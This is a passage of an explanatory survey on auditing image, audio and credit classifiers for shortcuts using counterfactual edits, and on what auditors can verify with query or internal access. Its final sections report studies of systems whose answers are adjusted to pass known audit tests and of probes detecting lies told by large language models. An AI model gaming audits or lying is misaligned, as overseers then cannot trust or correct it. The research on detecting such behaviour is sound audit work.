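The second classifier is an imperfect measure of the attribute in its name. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people label the same 1,000 CelebA photographs. The two disagreed about "pointy nose" in 490, close to what coin tosses would produce, and about "big nose" in 286, "smiling" in 141 and "male" in 23. CelebA's own labels are also inconsistent. Among 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces, the labels differed for "pointy nose" in 860 pairs and for "male" in 12. So it is unclear what a pointy-nose classifier has learned to detect, and a link between it and another classifier may have little to do with noses.

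Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari acknowledge this problem with two examples. If a cow classifier and a chicken classifier both give lower scores to pictures with beaches, adding a beach lowers both scores even though no animal has changed. If a cow classifier responds only to beaches and a beach classifier responds only to cows, removing the beach from a picture changes the cow score but not the beach score, so the auditor misses the shortcut. Cohen and colleagues suggest using several classifiers for each attribute, trained on different data.

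That advice matters for their own face experiment, because the 40 classifiers are one network with 40 last layers. The shared part turns a picture into a list of internal features, and each last layer weights them differently. Suppose one internal feature responds to shine on the cheeks, and the layers for "smiling" and "pointy nose" both give it positive weight. An edit that removes the shine will lower both scores, although neither the mouth nor the nose has changed. A smile classifier trained separately would be less likely to respond to the shine.

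Shared layers would be especially misleading when auditing for protected attributes. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, researchers retrained only the last part of several disease classifiers to predict age, sex and race, and found that the internal features contained significant information about all three. A race classifier made this way could respond to an edit even if the disease prediction ignored race. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, say it is unclear how to establish whether a classifier uses such information.

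The autoencoder is another possible cause, because it may change attributes together regardless of which ones the classifier uses. Other generators do this. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) shows examples where the ACE method was used to make women look older but put dark patches on their chins, apparently because older men in the data more often had beards. In *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025), using a generator to change a medical finding in chest X-rays also changed the patients' apparent race and sex.

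*Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021) shows how large the resulting errors can be. The researchers trained one smile classifier on data in which only men smiled and another on data without this bias. They edited faces with three methods and checked whether the gender had changed using a separate network, which recognised gender perfectly in their tests. The gender changed in 7% to 15% of pictures for the unbiased classifier, whose measured bias was at most 4%, and in 12% to 36% for the biased one, whose measured bias was 67% to 75%. Anyone judging by the edits would have overestimated the first classifier's bias and underestimated the second's.

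This also casts doubt on a repair that Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari propose. When they edited a face to lower its "heavy make-up" score, the lips shrank. They treated this as a spurious correlation in the classifier and corrected it by subtracting a multiple of the "big lips" score, after which the edit no longer changed the lips. But if the autoencoder had linked make-up to lip size and the classifier had ignored lip size, the correction would have made the classifier start relying on it.

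An auditor can separate these explanations by changing one part of the procedure at a time:

- If a link disappears when a separately trained classifier reads the same edits, the shared layers or the labels probably caused it. The training data for this classifier should not contain the suspected correlation. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) took this precaution with tissue images, where the type of tissue went with the hospital in the data for the classifier under study but not in the data for the one that read the edits.
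- If a link disappears with an autoencoder trained on different pictures, the first autoencoder probably caused it.
- If a link also appears for a classifier that is known to ignore the attribute, the edits are not evidence of reliance.

The most direct way to check whether a "male" classifier responds to lipstick is to test it on real before-and-after photographs, as with the eyeliner. This doesn't require an autoencoder.

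### What works with query access

Only the classifier that guides the edits has to supply gradients. The others just score the finished pictures, so an auditor can test a closed classifier this way. For example, the auditor could use an open classifier for "young" to edit 400 faces, then submit each unedited reconstruction and each edited version to a commercial service that rates portraits as "professional", which takes 800 queries. If the "young" scores fall by 0.60 on average and the "professional" scores fall by 0.12, the service responds to something that the open classifier associates with youth. This could be wrinkles, make-up or lighting, and the auditor would have to test each separately.

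This arrangement is a targeted test. For an open-ended search, the auditor would have to edit the pictures with a query-only method such as TIME and then run open classifiers on the results. Another option is the method in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, which uses a proxy model and a single picture to find an edit that can change the closed classifier's prediction across a whole dataset.

Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari say that their method can identify previously unknown features. The edits may well contain such features, but the other classifiers can detect only the attributes they were trained on. None of the 40 face classifiers detects watermarks, so an auditor who looked only at their scores could have missed a shortcut like the one in the apple photographs.

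## Tests on medical and audio classifiers whose shortcuts are known

An auditor of someone else's classifier has no list of its real shortcuts to check findings against. To measure how often counterfactual edits reveal a real shortcut and how often they raise a false alarm, researchers need classifiers whose shortcuts they already know. They usually make these by training on data chosen so that an irrelevant feature correlates with the label, and they train other classifiers on balanced data as controls.

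Shortcuts also arise in hospital data without anyone planting them. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* describes a pneumonia classifier that relied on markers in chest X-rays. Both the markers and the share of patients with pneumonia differed between hospitals. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip fracture classifier that relied on the type of scanner. These cases are less useful for measuring a method's reliability, because nobody has a complete list of the features the classifiers used.

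### Adding and removing a pacemaker

Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, planted shortcuts like those hospital data might contain. Pacemakers are a common treatment for heart disease and chest drains for lung disease, so a classifier can learn to recognise the treatment instead of the disease. The researchers also used ruler markings in skin images and, for comparison, smiles in CelebA faces, where the classifier predicts age.

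Their method, FastDiME, uses a separate classifier that recognises the shortcut itself, such as a pacemaker. As in DiME, gradients steer a diffusion model while it removes noise from the picture, but here they come from the pacemaker classifier and lead towards "pacemaker" or "no pacemaker". Instead of running the whole diffusion model again at every step to get a clean picture, FastDiME estimates it in one calculation:

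x̄ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε) / √ᾱₜ

Here xₜ is the noisy picture at step t, ε is the diffusion model's estimate of the noise in it, and ᾱₜ measures how much of the original picture remains, from 1 (all of it) to 0 (none). FastDiME edited 1,000 faces in 46 minutes, compared with about 12 hours for DiME. From halfway through the process, it also compares its estimated picture with the original, keeps the edits in the regions that differ most, and restores the rest. This helps confine the edit to the pacemaker.

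As with counterfactual alignment, the audited classifier only has to score the finished images. An outsider could therefore run this test, given enough X-rays labeled for pacemakers to train the other models. The test images don't need diagnoses.

### How the scores respond to shortcuts of different strengths

For each task, Weng and colleagues trained three classifiers, using training sets in which the shortcut appeared in 100%, 75% or 50% of the images with the target label, such as "enlarged heart". The 50% set was balanced. They then took a balanced set of test images, removed the shortcut from the images that had it and added it to those that didn't.

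The third column of the table gives the average size of the change in score, whether up or down. The last two columns take direction into account, so a negative number means the score moved the opposite way from what the shortcut would predict.

| Label and shortcut | Training images with the label that had the shortcut | Average size of change | Fall when removed | Rise when added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
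| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| | 75% | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| | 50% | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 100% | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| | 75% | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Malignant lesion, ruler | 100% | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| | 75% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| | 50% | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| Age, smile | 100% | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
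| | 75% | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| | 50% | 0.14 | 0.09 | −0.04 |

In all four tasks, the average size of the change ranks the three classifiers correctly, but an outside auditor usually has only one classifier and nothing to compare it with. The average change was 0.14 for the age classifier trained on balanced data and 0.13 for the collapsed-lung classifier trained with a perfect shortcut. Any cut-off low enough to flag the lung classifier would also have falsely flagged the age classifier.

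As with gender swaps in text, taking the direction of each change into account helps, because random rises and falls cancel out. For the heart classifiers, the average size of the change is similar at 75% and 50% (0.15 and 0.12), but the average fall after removing the pacemaker is clearly different (0.14 and −0.01).

It also helps to test both adding and removing a feature. Removing chest drains lowered the most biased lung classifier's score by only 0.04, possibly because the generator left traces of the tubes, but adding them raised it by 0.22. Checking the sign of the score change does not prevent every false alarm, though. Removing a smile lowered the balanced age classifier's score by 0.09, perhaps because the edit also changed how old the face looked.

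Comparing accuracy on biased and balanced test sets can reveal a problem with a classifier but can't identify the feature responsible. The most biased heart classifier had an AUC of 98% on test images with the same bias as its training data and 58% on balanced ones. If X-rays with pacemakers also tended to have text markers, either feature could explain the gap. An edit that changes only the pacemaker can distinguish its effect from that of the markers.

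The AUC also suggests that the edits were incomplete. Flipping the shortcut in every image of a balanced set produces another balanced set, so perfect edits should leave the AUC about the same. But it rose from 58% to 63% for the most biased heart classifier and from 70% to 79% for the most biased skin classifier. Perhaps the generated and half-erased shortcuts affected the classifiers' predictions less than real ones did. In that case, the table understates how much these classifiers relied on the shortcuts.

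Weng and colleagues were more concerned about side changes, such as a heart that shrinks when the generator removes the pacemaker. To reduce this risk, they trained the medical shortcut classifiers only on images of diseased patients, so that the disease could not help predict the shortcut. Some edits also failed because the shortcut classifier's prediction changed before the image had visibly changed, after which the classifier no longer guided the generator.

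### Removing the scanner site from a classifier's internal features

In *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier that detected Parkinson's disease in brain scans and had no planted shortcut. The scans came from 835 people, 426 of whom had the disease, at nine sites. The researchers wanted to know whether the classifier used information about sex or site, a question Glocker and colleagues had raised for chest X-rays.

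They trained a causal generative model, used it to remove one attribute at a time from the features in the classifier's second-to-last layer, and measured how well the classifier still performed. Removing site lowered the AUC from 74% to 65%, while removing sex changed it by only 0.4 percentage points. Site accounted for about 38% of the classifier's advantage over guessing, by the formula Gadgil and colleagues used for hair and race.

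The researchers conclude that the classifier used site, but not sex, as a shortcut. The conclusion about sex is less certain than it sounds, because a change in AUC measures how much an attribute helped the classifier tell patients from healthy people in this dataset. If both groups contained similar shares of men, relying on sex would have helped very little, but individual scores could still have depended on it. Comparing each person's score before and after removing sex would test this.

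The result for site depends on the generative model removing the effect of the site without removing signs of the disease. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* notes that most, if not all, image generators built on explicit causal models assume no unobserved confounders, which are hidden factors that influence several of the variables. Real data probably violate this assumption. The method also needs the classifier's internal features, so an auditor with only query access could not use it.

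### Looking for a shortcut nobody has named

Before these tests began, the testers suspected that the classifiers relied on pacemakers, scanner sites or sex. Adebayo and colleagues compared this situation with one in which the tester does not know what to look for. Their study included saliency maps, a method that measures how strongly a classifier responds to a concept the user names, and another that lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction. It did not include counterfactual explanations.

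The researchers planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. When the tester knew the shortcut, the saliency maps and the concept method could detect the tag and the stripes but were much less effective at detecting the blur.

The saliency maps also raised false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For the dog photographs, the simplest type of map scored 0.71 for a classifier that relied on the tag and 0.76 for one that did not, so an auditor would have seen the tag highlighted in both cases. Pasting the tag onto ordinary photographs does distinguish the two classifiers, and Adebayo and colleagues had used this test to establish which classifiers relied on the tag.

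In their study, 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Even among those warned about possible shortcuts, only users of the concept method rejected the flawed classifier, with a median rating of 2. The warning may also have made these users more suspicious in general, since their median rating for a sound classifier was 3, compared with 4 among users of the same method who had received no warning.

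Someone who doesn't know about the hospital tag may inspect only pictures without it, where a saliency map has no tag to highlight. An open-ended counterfactual search could add the tag, as the search for "white shark" added a grid to a picture of a coral reef.

### People looking for planted biases

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether counterfactual images help people find biases. They invented two animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training pictures, the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks also correlated with the label, while the background colour and the animal's posture did not.

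Because software drew the pictures, the researchers could change one attribute and nothing else, then measure how the classifier responded. Changing the colour reversed its answer in 7.1% of pictures, changing the block shape in 3.9%, bending the animal in 3.6% and changing the background in 2.6%. Counting reversals therefore barely separated the block shape, a planted bias, from the two irrelevant attributes, bending and background. Fitting a straight line between the change in an attribute and the change in score, which takes direction into account, separated them much better. The line explained 75% of the variation for colour and 31% for block shape, but less than 1% for bending or the background.

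The researchers then randomly assigned 240 people to see counterfactual images, automatically discovered concepts, or ordinary pictures sorted by the classifier's score. Each participant saw 50 images and judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. The table shows the share of correct answers for two of the groups, excluding people who misunderstood the task or copied answers.

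| Attribute | Correct answer | Counterfactual images | Sorted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 100% | 85.9% |
| Colour | Relevant | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| All five | | 84.5% | 80.8% |

The overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). Counterfactual images helped more people find the colour bias than sorted pictures did, but they also led 21% to report that the background mattered, compared with 4% for sorted pictures. The group that saw concepts did far worse than either, with 32% of answers correct, below the 50% expected from guessing.

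The false alarms arose because the counterfactual images also shifted the background colour, by about a tenth as much as the animal's colour. Twenty-one participants mentioned noticing this shift, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant. The shift occurred even though the researchers generated the images with the classifier itself rather than a separate generator. The classifier was an invertible network, which can turn its internal features back into a picture exactly, so they only had to move those features in the direction that changed the score.

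The sorted pictures performed well, and sorting requires only a collection of pictures and their scores, so it makes sense for an outsider to try this before building a generator. But because Sixt and colleagues gave participants a list of five attributes to judge, their study does not show how many people would have noticed an unmentioned bias with either kind of image.

### Using counterfactuals to correct a classifier

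Delzer and Bender's April 2026 reproducibility study tested whether counterfactuals can help correct shortcuts. This gives indirect evidence about detection, since edits that never expose the shortcut are unlikely to help remove it. Most of their experiments used only 1,000 training and validation images. In the more biased versions of their datasets, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of these images. One classifier had to recognise breast cancer in tissue images from two hospitals, whose images had different colour casts. It was 99% accurate on validation images with the same bias but only 55% on balanced test images.

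Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) generates four edited versions of each picture with SCE, the gradient method that later proved slow on celebrity faces. A teacher then judges whether each edit really changed the class. In practice the teacher would be a human expert, but in these experiments it was a second classifier trained on unbiased data. If the first classifier changes its answer and the teacher does not, the edit has probably exposed a shortcut. CFKD then adds the edited picture to the training data with its original label and retrains the first classifier's last layer.

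Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods on nine datasets. They scored each method by its average accuracy across four groups of pictures, one for each combination of label and shortcut. CFKD came first on six datasets and second on two others. It raised the accuracy of a smile classifier with a planted watermark shortcut from 51% to 80%. It also raised accuracy from 73% to 84% on pictures of ovarian follicles, which contained a natural shortcut. Follicle size correlated with maturity but was not a valid way to judge it.

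CFKD failed on a second version of the tissue data, in which cancer was rare in images from one hospital but healthy tissue was equally common in images from both. Average accuracy stayed at 75.4%, and accuracy for the worst group fell from 42% to 36%. These figures alone do not show whether the edits missed the colour cast or the retraining failed to use the edits.

The study also tested Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which looks for shortcuts by sorting the saliency maps for many pictures into groups, in the hope that pictures on which the classifier used the shortcut end up together. Delzer and Bender could not get usable groups for four of the nine datasets. For some of the others, they had to make so many adjustments that they doubt whether someone who did not already know the shortcut could have found it.

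Bender helped to develop CFKD and SCE, so this was not an independent test of either. The teacher was also unusually well informed, because it was trained on data without the shortcut. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes a useful control, a "random teacher" that accepts or rejects edits at random. If a classifier improves as much with the random teacher, the improvement comes from the extra pictures, not the teacher's decisions.

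An outsider cannot retrain a company's classifier but could take on the teacher's role. People would judge whether each edit that changed the classifier's answer also changed the true class. The share of edits that did not change the true class would roughly measure how often the wrong features can sway the classifier, provided the edits were not adversarial examples.

### Silence in recordings of fake speech

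Most of these image tests depend on a generator, which can introduce unintended changes. Sound recordings allow a simpler edit, because cutting silence from the start and end leaves the rest of the recording unchanged.

Fake-speech detectors classify a recording as genuine or computer-generated, for example to protect systems that identify people by voice. In ASVspoof 2019, a standard dataset for training and testing them, genuine recordings have longer silences at the start and end than fake ones. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (Elabid and Arar, 2026) reports that earlier researchers could distinguish the two well above chance from the length of the silence alone.

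Elabid and Arar built detectors on each of the 12 layers of WavLM, a public speech model. They trained each detector on either original or trimmed recordings and tested it on both. Trimming removed any part at the start or end that was more than 40 decibels quieter than the loudest part. They measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where a detector rejects genuine recordings at the same rate as it accepts fake ones.

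When detectors were trained on the original recordings, trimming only the test recordings raised their equal error rate by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the detector. The effect also varied among the 13 methods used to synthesize the test set's fake speech. The error rate rose by 17 to 24 points for one method and fell slightly for another, so an auditor who tested a detector on fakes from only one method could miss the shortcut.

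Even this edit can have side effects. At stricter thresholds of 20 or 15 decibels, trimming may remove quiet speech as well as silence. WavLM's first layer rescales the sound using averages over the whole recording, so adding silence also changes how the model represents the speech. When Elabid and Arar padded untrimmed recordings with zeros, the fourth-layer features of the original part changed by 31% on average. Cutting silence must affect the same averages, so some of the change in a detector's output could come from this rescaling, even if the detector had not learned to use silence as a cue.

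In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) inserted four seconds of silence or noise before or after the speech. They measured the detection cost, a weighted combination of both kinds of error in which 0 is perfect, and report how much it rose relative to the original cost. For one detector, the increase was 63.73 times the original cost, partly because that cost was only 0.004. The table converts their results for silence before the speech into approximate costs.

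| Training data | Trimming during training | Original recordings | Silence added to fakes only | Silence added to all recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | No | 0.004 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| ASVspoof 2019 and 5 | No | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| ASVspoof 2019 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| ASVspoof 2019 and 5 | Yes | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

The first two detectors made many more mistakes when the fakes began with silence, and adding silence to the genuine recordings as well made almost no difference. A detector that treats a long silence as a sign of genuine speech would behave this way. Training on more data did not remove the shortcut, because the additional recordings had the same difference in silence between genuine and fake speech.

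Rubio and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the detectors trained with trimming no longer depended on silence at all. The third detector's cost rose by about half when silence was added only to the fakes, and the fourth detector's cost doubled when silence was added to all the recordings. The detectors trained with trimming also did much worse on the original recordings, although other changes to their training, such as background noise, may have contributed.

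The relative figures also exaggerate the difference between the 2019 and 2021 data. In ASVspoof 2021, the organisers had removed the silence at the start of genuine recordings. The relative increase in the first detector's cost from adding silence to the fakes was 63.73 on the 2019 data and 0.57 on the 2021 data. But its original cost on the 2021 data was 0.302, so the absolute increase there was about 0.17, compared with about 0.25 on the 2019 data.

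The edit was extreme. It added four seconds of silence, which is much longer than the silences in the training recordings and about as long as the clips the detectors had trained on. It must have either made the clips much longer than usual or displaced some of the speech. Adding half a second would be a more realistic test.

Rubio and colleagues also compared silence with edits that should harm any detector. Removing all sound below 2 kilohertz from every recording raised the cost for all detectors, including those trained with trimming, so they concluded that this edit had removed real evidence of synthesis. Compressing recordings with a mobile phone standard raised the cost by similar proportions, 68% for detectors trained with trimming and 81% for those trained without it. An edit that harms only the detectors that could have learned a shortcut is better evidence of that shortcut than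 an edit that harms them all.

An outsider could run the silence test on a commercial detector by submitting each recording twice, with and without its silence. In *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026) recommend looking beyond error rates and use a statistical model to estimate how properties of the data affect a voice classifier's scores.

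## What an auditor can verify when a lender supplies the explanations

Most of the auditors discussed so far made their own edits, but a refused loan applicant usually has only the lender's explanation, which the lender may have chosen from several. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) investigated in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* whether an outside auditor can tell that a lender has picked the explanations that suit it.

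They begin with a fictional lender whose model uses income, gender and years worked. It refuses a woman a loan, she asks why, and the lender finds two counterfactuals. She would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years, or if she had been a man. The lender claims to prefer explanations that change the fewest features, which favours the second, but it gives her the first. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and gets the loan. Everything the lender told her was true, but she never learns that the decision depended on her gender.

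### What counts as cherry-picking

Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking relative to a procedure, which consists of one or more models, one or more search methods, and a criterion for ranking counterfactuals. Running every method on every model produces candidate counterfactuals for each applicant. The criterion ranks them, and a fixed rule breaks ties. A lender cherry-picks if it reports any candidate other than the top-ranked one. If a search method involves random choices, each seed (the number that determines those choices) counts as a separate method.

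The table shows their worked example. The applicant is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000, and each of the five candidates would get her the loan.

| Candidate | Changes | Features changed | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income €28,000, man | 2 | 1.044 |
| 2 | Income €30,000, permanent job, age 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| 3 | Income €26,000, permanent job, age 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
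| 4 | Income €35,000, man, age 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| 5 | Income €30,000, man, permanent job, age 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

Candidate 1 changes the fewest features, so a lender that ranks candidates by number of changes is cherry-picking if it reports candidate 3. But the lender can look at the candidates first and then claim that it ranks them by distance, which puts candidate 3 narrowly ahead. Both criteria are common and sound reasonable. The distance calculation divides income and age by their ranges within the example, and a different scale could put candidate 1 first. Hinns and colleagues call it "omittance" when the account given to an auditor leaves out part of the real procedure.

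The definition does not cover a lender that openly declares that its search never changes gender, as much of the literature on advising applicants recommends. This rule removes candidates 1, 4 and 5 from the list, so the lender can report candidate 3 without cherry-picking. The applicant learns no more about the role of gender than if the lender had hidden it.

### Access to the explanation procedure

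Hinns and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to the procedure, which are separate from the levels of access to the classifier.

With full access, the auditor gets the code, the model, the seeds and the ranking criterion, and can rerun everything. With partial access, the auditor lacks some of these. For example, the model may be private, or the lender may not have recorded the seeds. With access to explanations only, the auditor sees just what applicants received, as would journalists who collected explanations from refused applicants.

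Even with full access, an auditor can verify only the procedure that the lender states. If the lender tried 20 random seeds and disclosed only the one it liked, the auditor could reproduce that run exactly without learning about the other 19.

### Rerunning the search on income data

Hinns and colleagues tested what an auditor would find in practice, using the Adult census dataset and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. They generated counterfactuals with DiCE random. This method replaces one randomly chosen feature with a value from another person's record, then tries two features, then three, and stops as soon as the prediction changes.

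In the first experiment, the provider of the explanations ran the search with ten seeds for each of ten people. It claimed to report the closest result, but it avoided any counterfactual that changed sex, relationship status or marital status. The auditor, who had full access, detected this selection by rerunning the search and finding that some of the reported explanations were not the closest.

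In the second experiment, the provider claimed to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes but secretly avoided the same three features. The auditor found no discrepancy for the first ten people. When the auditor checked 100, eight of the reported explanations changed more features than necessary.

If 8% of explanations reveal the selection, an auditor who checks ten at random has a 43% chance of finding none of them, and needs to check 36 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The eight discrepancies understate how often the provider could hide something. If changing either sex or occupation alone would reverse a prediction, the two explanations tie at one change each, and the provider can report the occupation without breaking its stated rule. Hinns and colleagues say that ties are not evidence of cherry-picking, but that frequent ties cast doubt on the criterion.

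The third experiment tested whether an auditor without the seeds could detect the selection from the general quality of the explanations. Hinns and colleagues varied the model's seed 50 times and the search's seed 50 times. They ran each version twice, once letting the search change any feature and once excluding the sensitive ones, making 200 runs. For each run, they averaged the number of changed features over the same 500 people.

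In 25 of the 100 matched pairs, the search that avoided sensitive features changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted one, even though it had fewer options. This can happen because DiCE stops at the first counterfactual that works, and it may find a simple one sooner when it has fewer features to search. Changing the seed often affected the quality measures more than excluding the sensitive features did. Switching to another of DiCE's search methods affected them even more.

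These results show that average quality is a poor way to detect selection, but an auditor could look at the content of the explanations instead. Suppose an auditor reruns the stated search on 500 people and 40 of the resulting explanations change the person's sex, but none of the 500 explanations the lender issued do. Random variation would be very unlikely to produce this difference. The auditor needs a working copy of the procedure for this check, because otherwise they would not know how many changes of sex to expect.

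### Why an auditor cannot certify that nothing was hidden

An auditor can prove cherry-picking by finding one candidate explanation that ranks above the reported one, but proving that there was none requires ruling out every such candidate. Hinns and colleagues show that this is impossible without limits on the models, search methods and criteria that the lender might have used. Any imaginable explanation could come from some combination of model and method, so the auditor would never finish checking candidates.

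Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the list of candidates is usually finite, but it is still far too long to check. If the procedure is limited to one declared model, one method and ten declared seeds, as in the first experiment, an auditor can check every candidate, although this only verifies the declared procedure.

An auditor can also detect a false account when the type of model is limited. Hinns and colleagues describe a rule that approves people of one gender only if they earn more than €50,000, and people of the other gender only if they don't. Its counterfactuals show that some rejected applicants would be approved if they earned more, and others if they earned less. A linear model cannot produce this pattern, because it gives income the same weight for everyone. If a lender issued such explanations and said its model was linear, the auditor would know the claim was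 false. Banks have long used linear scorecards, but the law does not generally require them to. A flexible model, such as a large neural network, could produce almost any pattern.

### Safeguards, and a simpler test

Because detection is so difficult, Hinns and colleagues recommend limiting the lender's choices beforehand. Lenders should disclose the complete procedure, including all settings and seeds, and how much computation the search may use. They should state this limit in steps rather than time, since a faster computer gets further in the same time. A policy should fix the seeds in advance or require results from several seeds. Regulators and industries such as banking should agree on standard models, search methods and ranking criteria. Auditors should rerun the declared procedure and test how much the explanations change with different seeds.

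These measures would make explanations more trustworthy, but an auditor who can query the model often doesn't need them to answer the more important question of whether a decision depended on a protected attribute. In the fictional example, the auditor could submit the woman's application with only her gender changed and learn from that single query that the decision depended on it, regardless of which explanation the lender gave her or why.

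The auditor can also check an explanation that the lender supplies. The auditor submits the changed record to see whether it gets the loan, then restores the original values one at a time, as with the law school grades. Any protected attribute that the explanation leaves unchanged still needs a separate test.

A lender can build a model that treats applicants unfairly but still produces reassuring counterfactuals. This is another reason to test the model on real applications instead of relying on its explanations.

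### When queries are enough

Auditing a model by querying it works only if its answers are genuine. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know how an auditor will test a system can adjust its answers to those tests without fixing the underlying problem. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much different resources help auditors detect such answers and carry out two other tasks.

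For each task, they trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model a probe had access to, how many queries it had, and how many parameters it contained, which they used as a measure of computing power. At the lowest level of access, a probe received only the model's prediction. The next level added the raw score, and further levels added the model's hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. They trained the probes 64 times for every combination.

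The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between two groups in the classifier's average prediction. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data with five features, one of which was a protected attribute. They rewarded some classifiers for having a large gap and penalised others for it. A probe received between 4 and 100 queries with the classifier's answers and estimated the gap, which can range from 0 to 1.

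| Resource increased | Reduction in average error |
|---|---|
| Size of the probe | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Number of queries, with medium or large probes | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Access to the classifier's internals | 0.01 to 0.03 |

Internal access helped little because the gap in approval rates can be measured from the outputs. An auditor can estimate it without a probe by subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's. The standard error of this estimate is at most 0.10 with 50 people in each group and at most 0.01 with 5,000.

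A model can have a fairness gap without using the protected attribute, because the groups may differ in income or other features. Changing the attribute and querying the model again is a better test of whether the model uses it. This test also depends only on outputs, so internal access should again add little, but Goyal and colleagues did not check this.

In the second task, the probe had to distinguish genuine answers from manipulated ones. For half of the examples, the researchers replaced the classifier's answer to a query with its answer to a similar input that received the opposite prediction. With predictions alone, the probe did no better than guessing (an AUC of about 50%), regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a single "approve" looks the same whichever application it belongs to.

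Internal access clearly helped. On average, the raw score added 8 percentage points to the AUC, the last hidden layer added 6, the middle one almost nothing, and the first one 5. Even so, the average AUC was only about 69%. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, but larger probes rarely did.

These classifiers were tiny, and the researchers studied only one kind of manipulation, so the numbers may not apply to a real lender's model. The auditor would also need to know that the internals supplied were genuine. An auditor without internal access can instead collect decisions that real applicants received and submit the same applications during the audit. If the decisions differ and the lender has not updated its model, the audit is probably not testing the system that customers face.

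The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models. Access to one hidden layer raised the AUC by 13 points on average, and each further layer added 1 point or less. With full access and the most data, the probes reached 99% on the type of lie they were trained on but only 67% on other types. For some types, more access made the results worse. Goyal and colleagues conclude that audit rules should specify access, data and computing power together, based on what the audit is meant to find.

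This partly supports Casper and colleagues, who argue that query access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Query access was clearly insufficient for detecting manipulated answers, but it was nearly as good as full access for measuring a fairness gap. Casper and colleagues also say that many query-based counterfactual explanations are misleading because they do not reliably identify which features caused an output. That is a serious problem for complex searches, but much less so when the auditor changes only one column of a table.

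They also recommend giving auditors "outside-the-box" access, such as documentation, training data and the results of internal tests. This could be more useful than the model's weights for detecting cherry-picking, because a complete log of the lender's searches would show which explanations it had found and withheld. With only the weights, an auditor could learn which explanations the lender could have found, but not which ones it did find.

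### What companies object to

Companies say they limit access mainly because it could expose trade secrets, reveal personal data, or let someone copy the model. The developers of one skin cancer classifier withheld their latest version's weights from auditors for commercial reasons.

Withholding the weights does not remove these risks. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used ordinary queries to work out characteristics of models, extract training data and train imitations. A simple credit model is especially easy to copy. If a lender's score is a weighted sum of ten features plus a constant, eleven well-chosen queries that return the score are enough to calculate every weight. A lender could reduce this risk by returning only labels or limiting the number of queries, but either would make the audit less sensitive.

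Casper and colleagues accept that leaks are a concern but think companies can manage them. Besides letting auditors run computations remotely, a company could give them a mock model and mock data to develop their tests on, then run the finished tests on the real system. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Financial auditing offers a precedent for confidentiality clauses and rules against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

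Some companies have also argued that auditors do not need internal access. While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The fairness-gap results suggest the claim is reasonable for some questions, but the manipulation results contradict it as a general rule.

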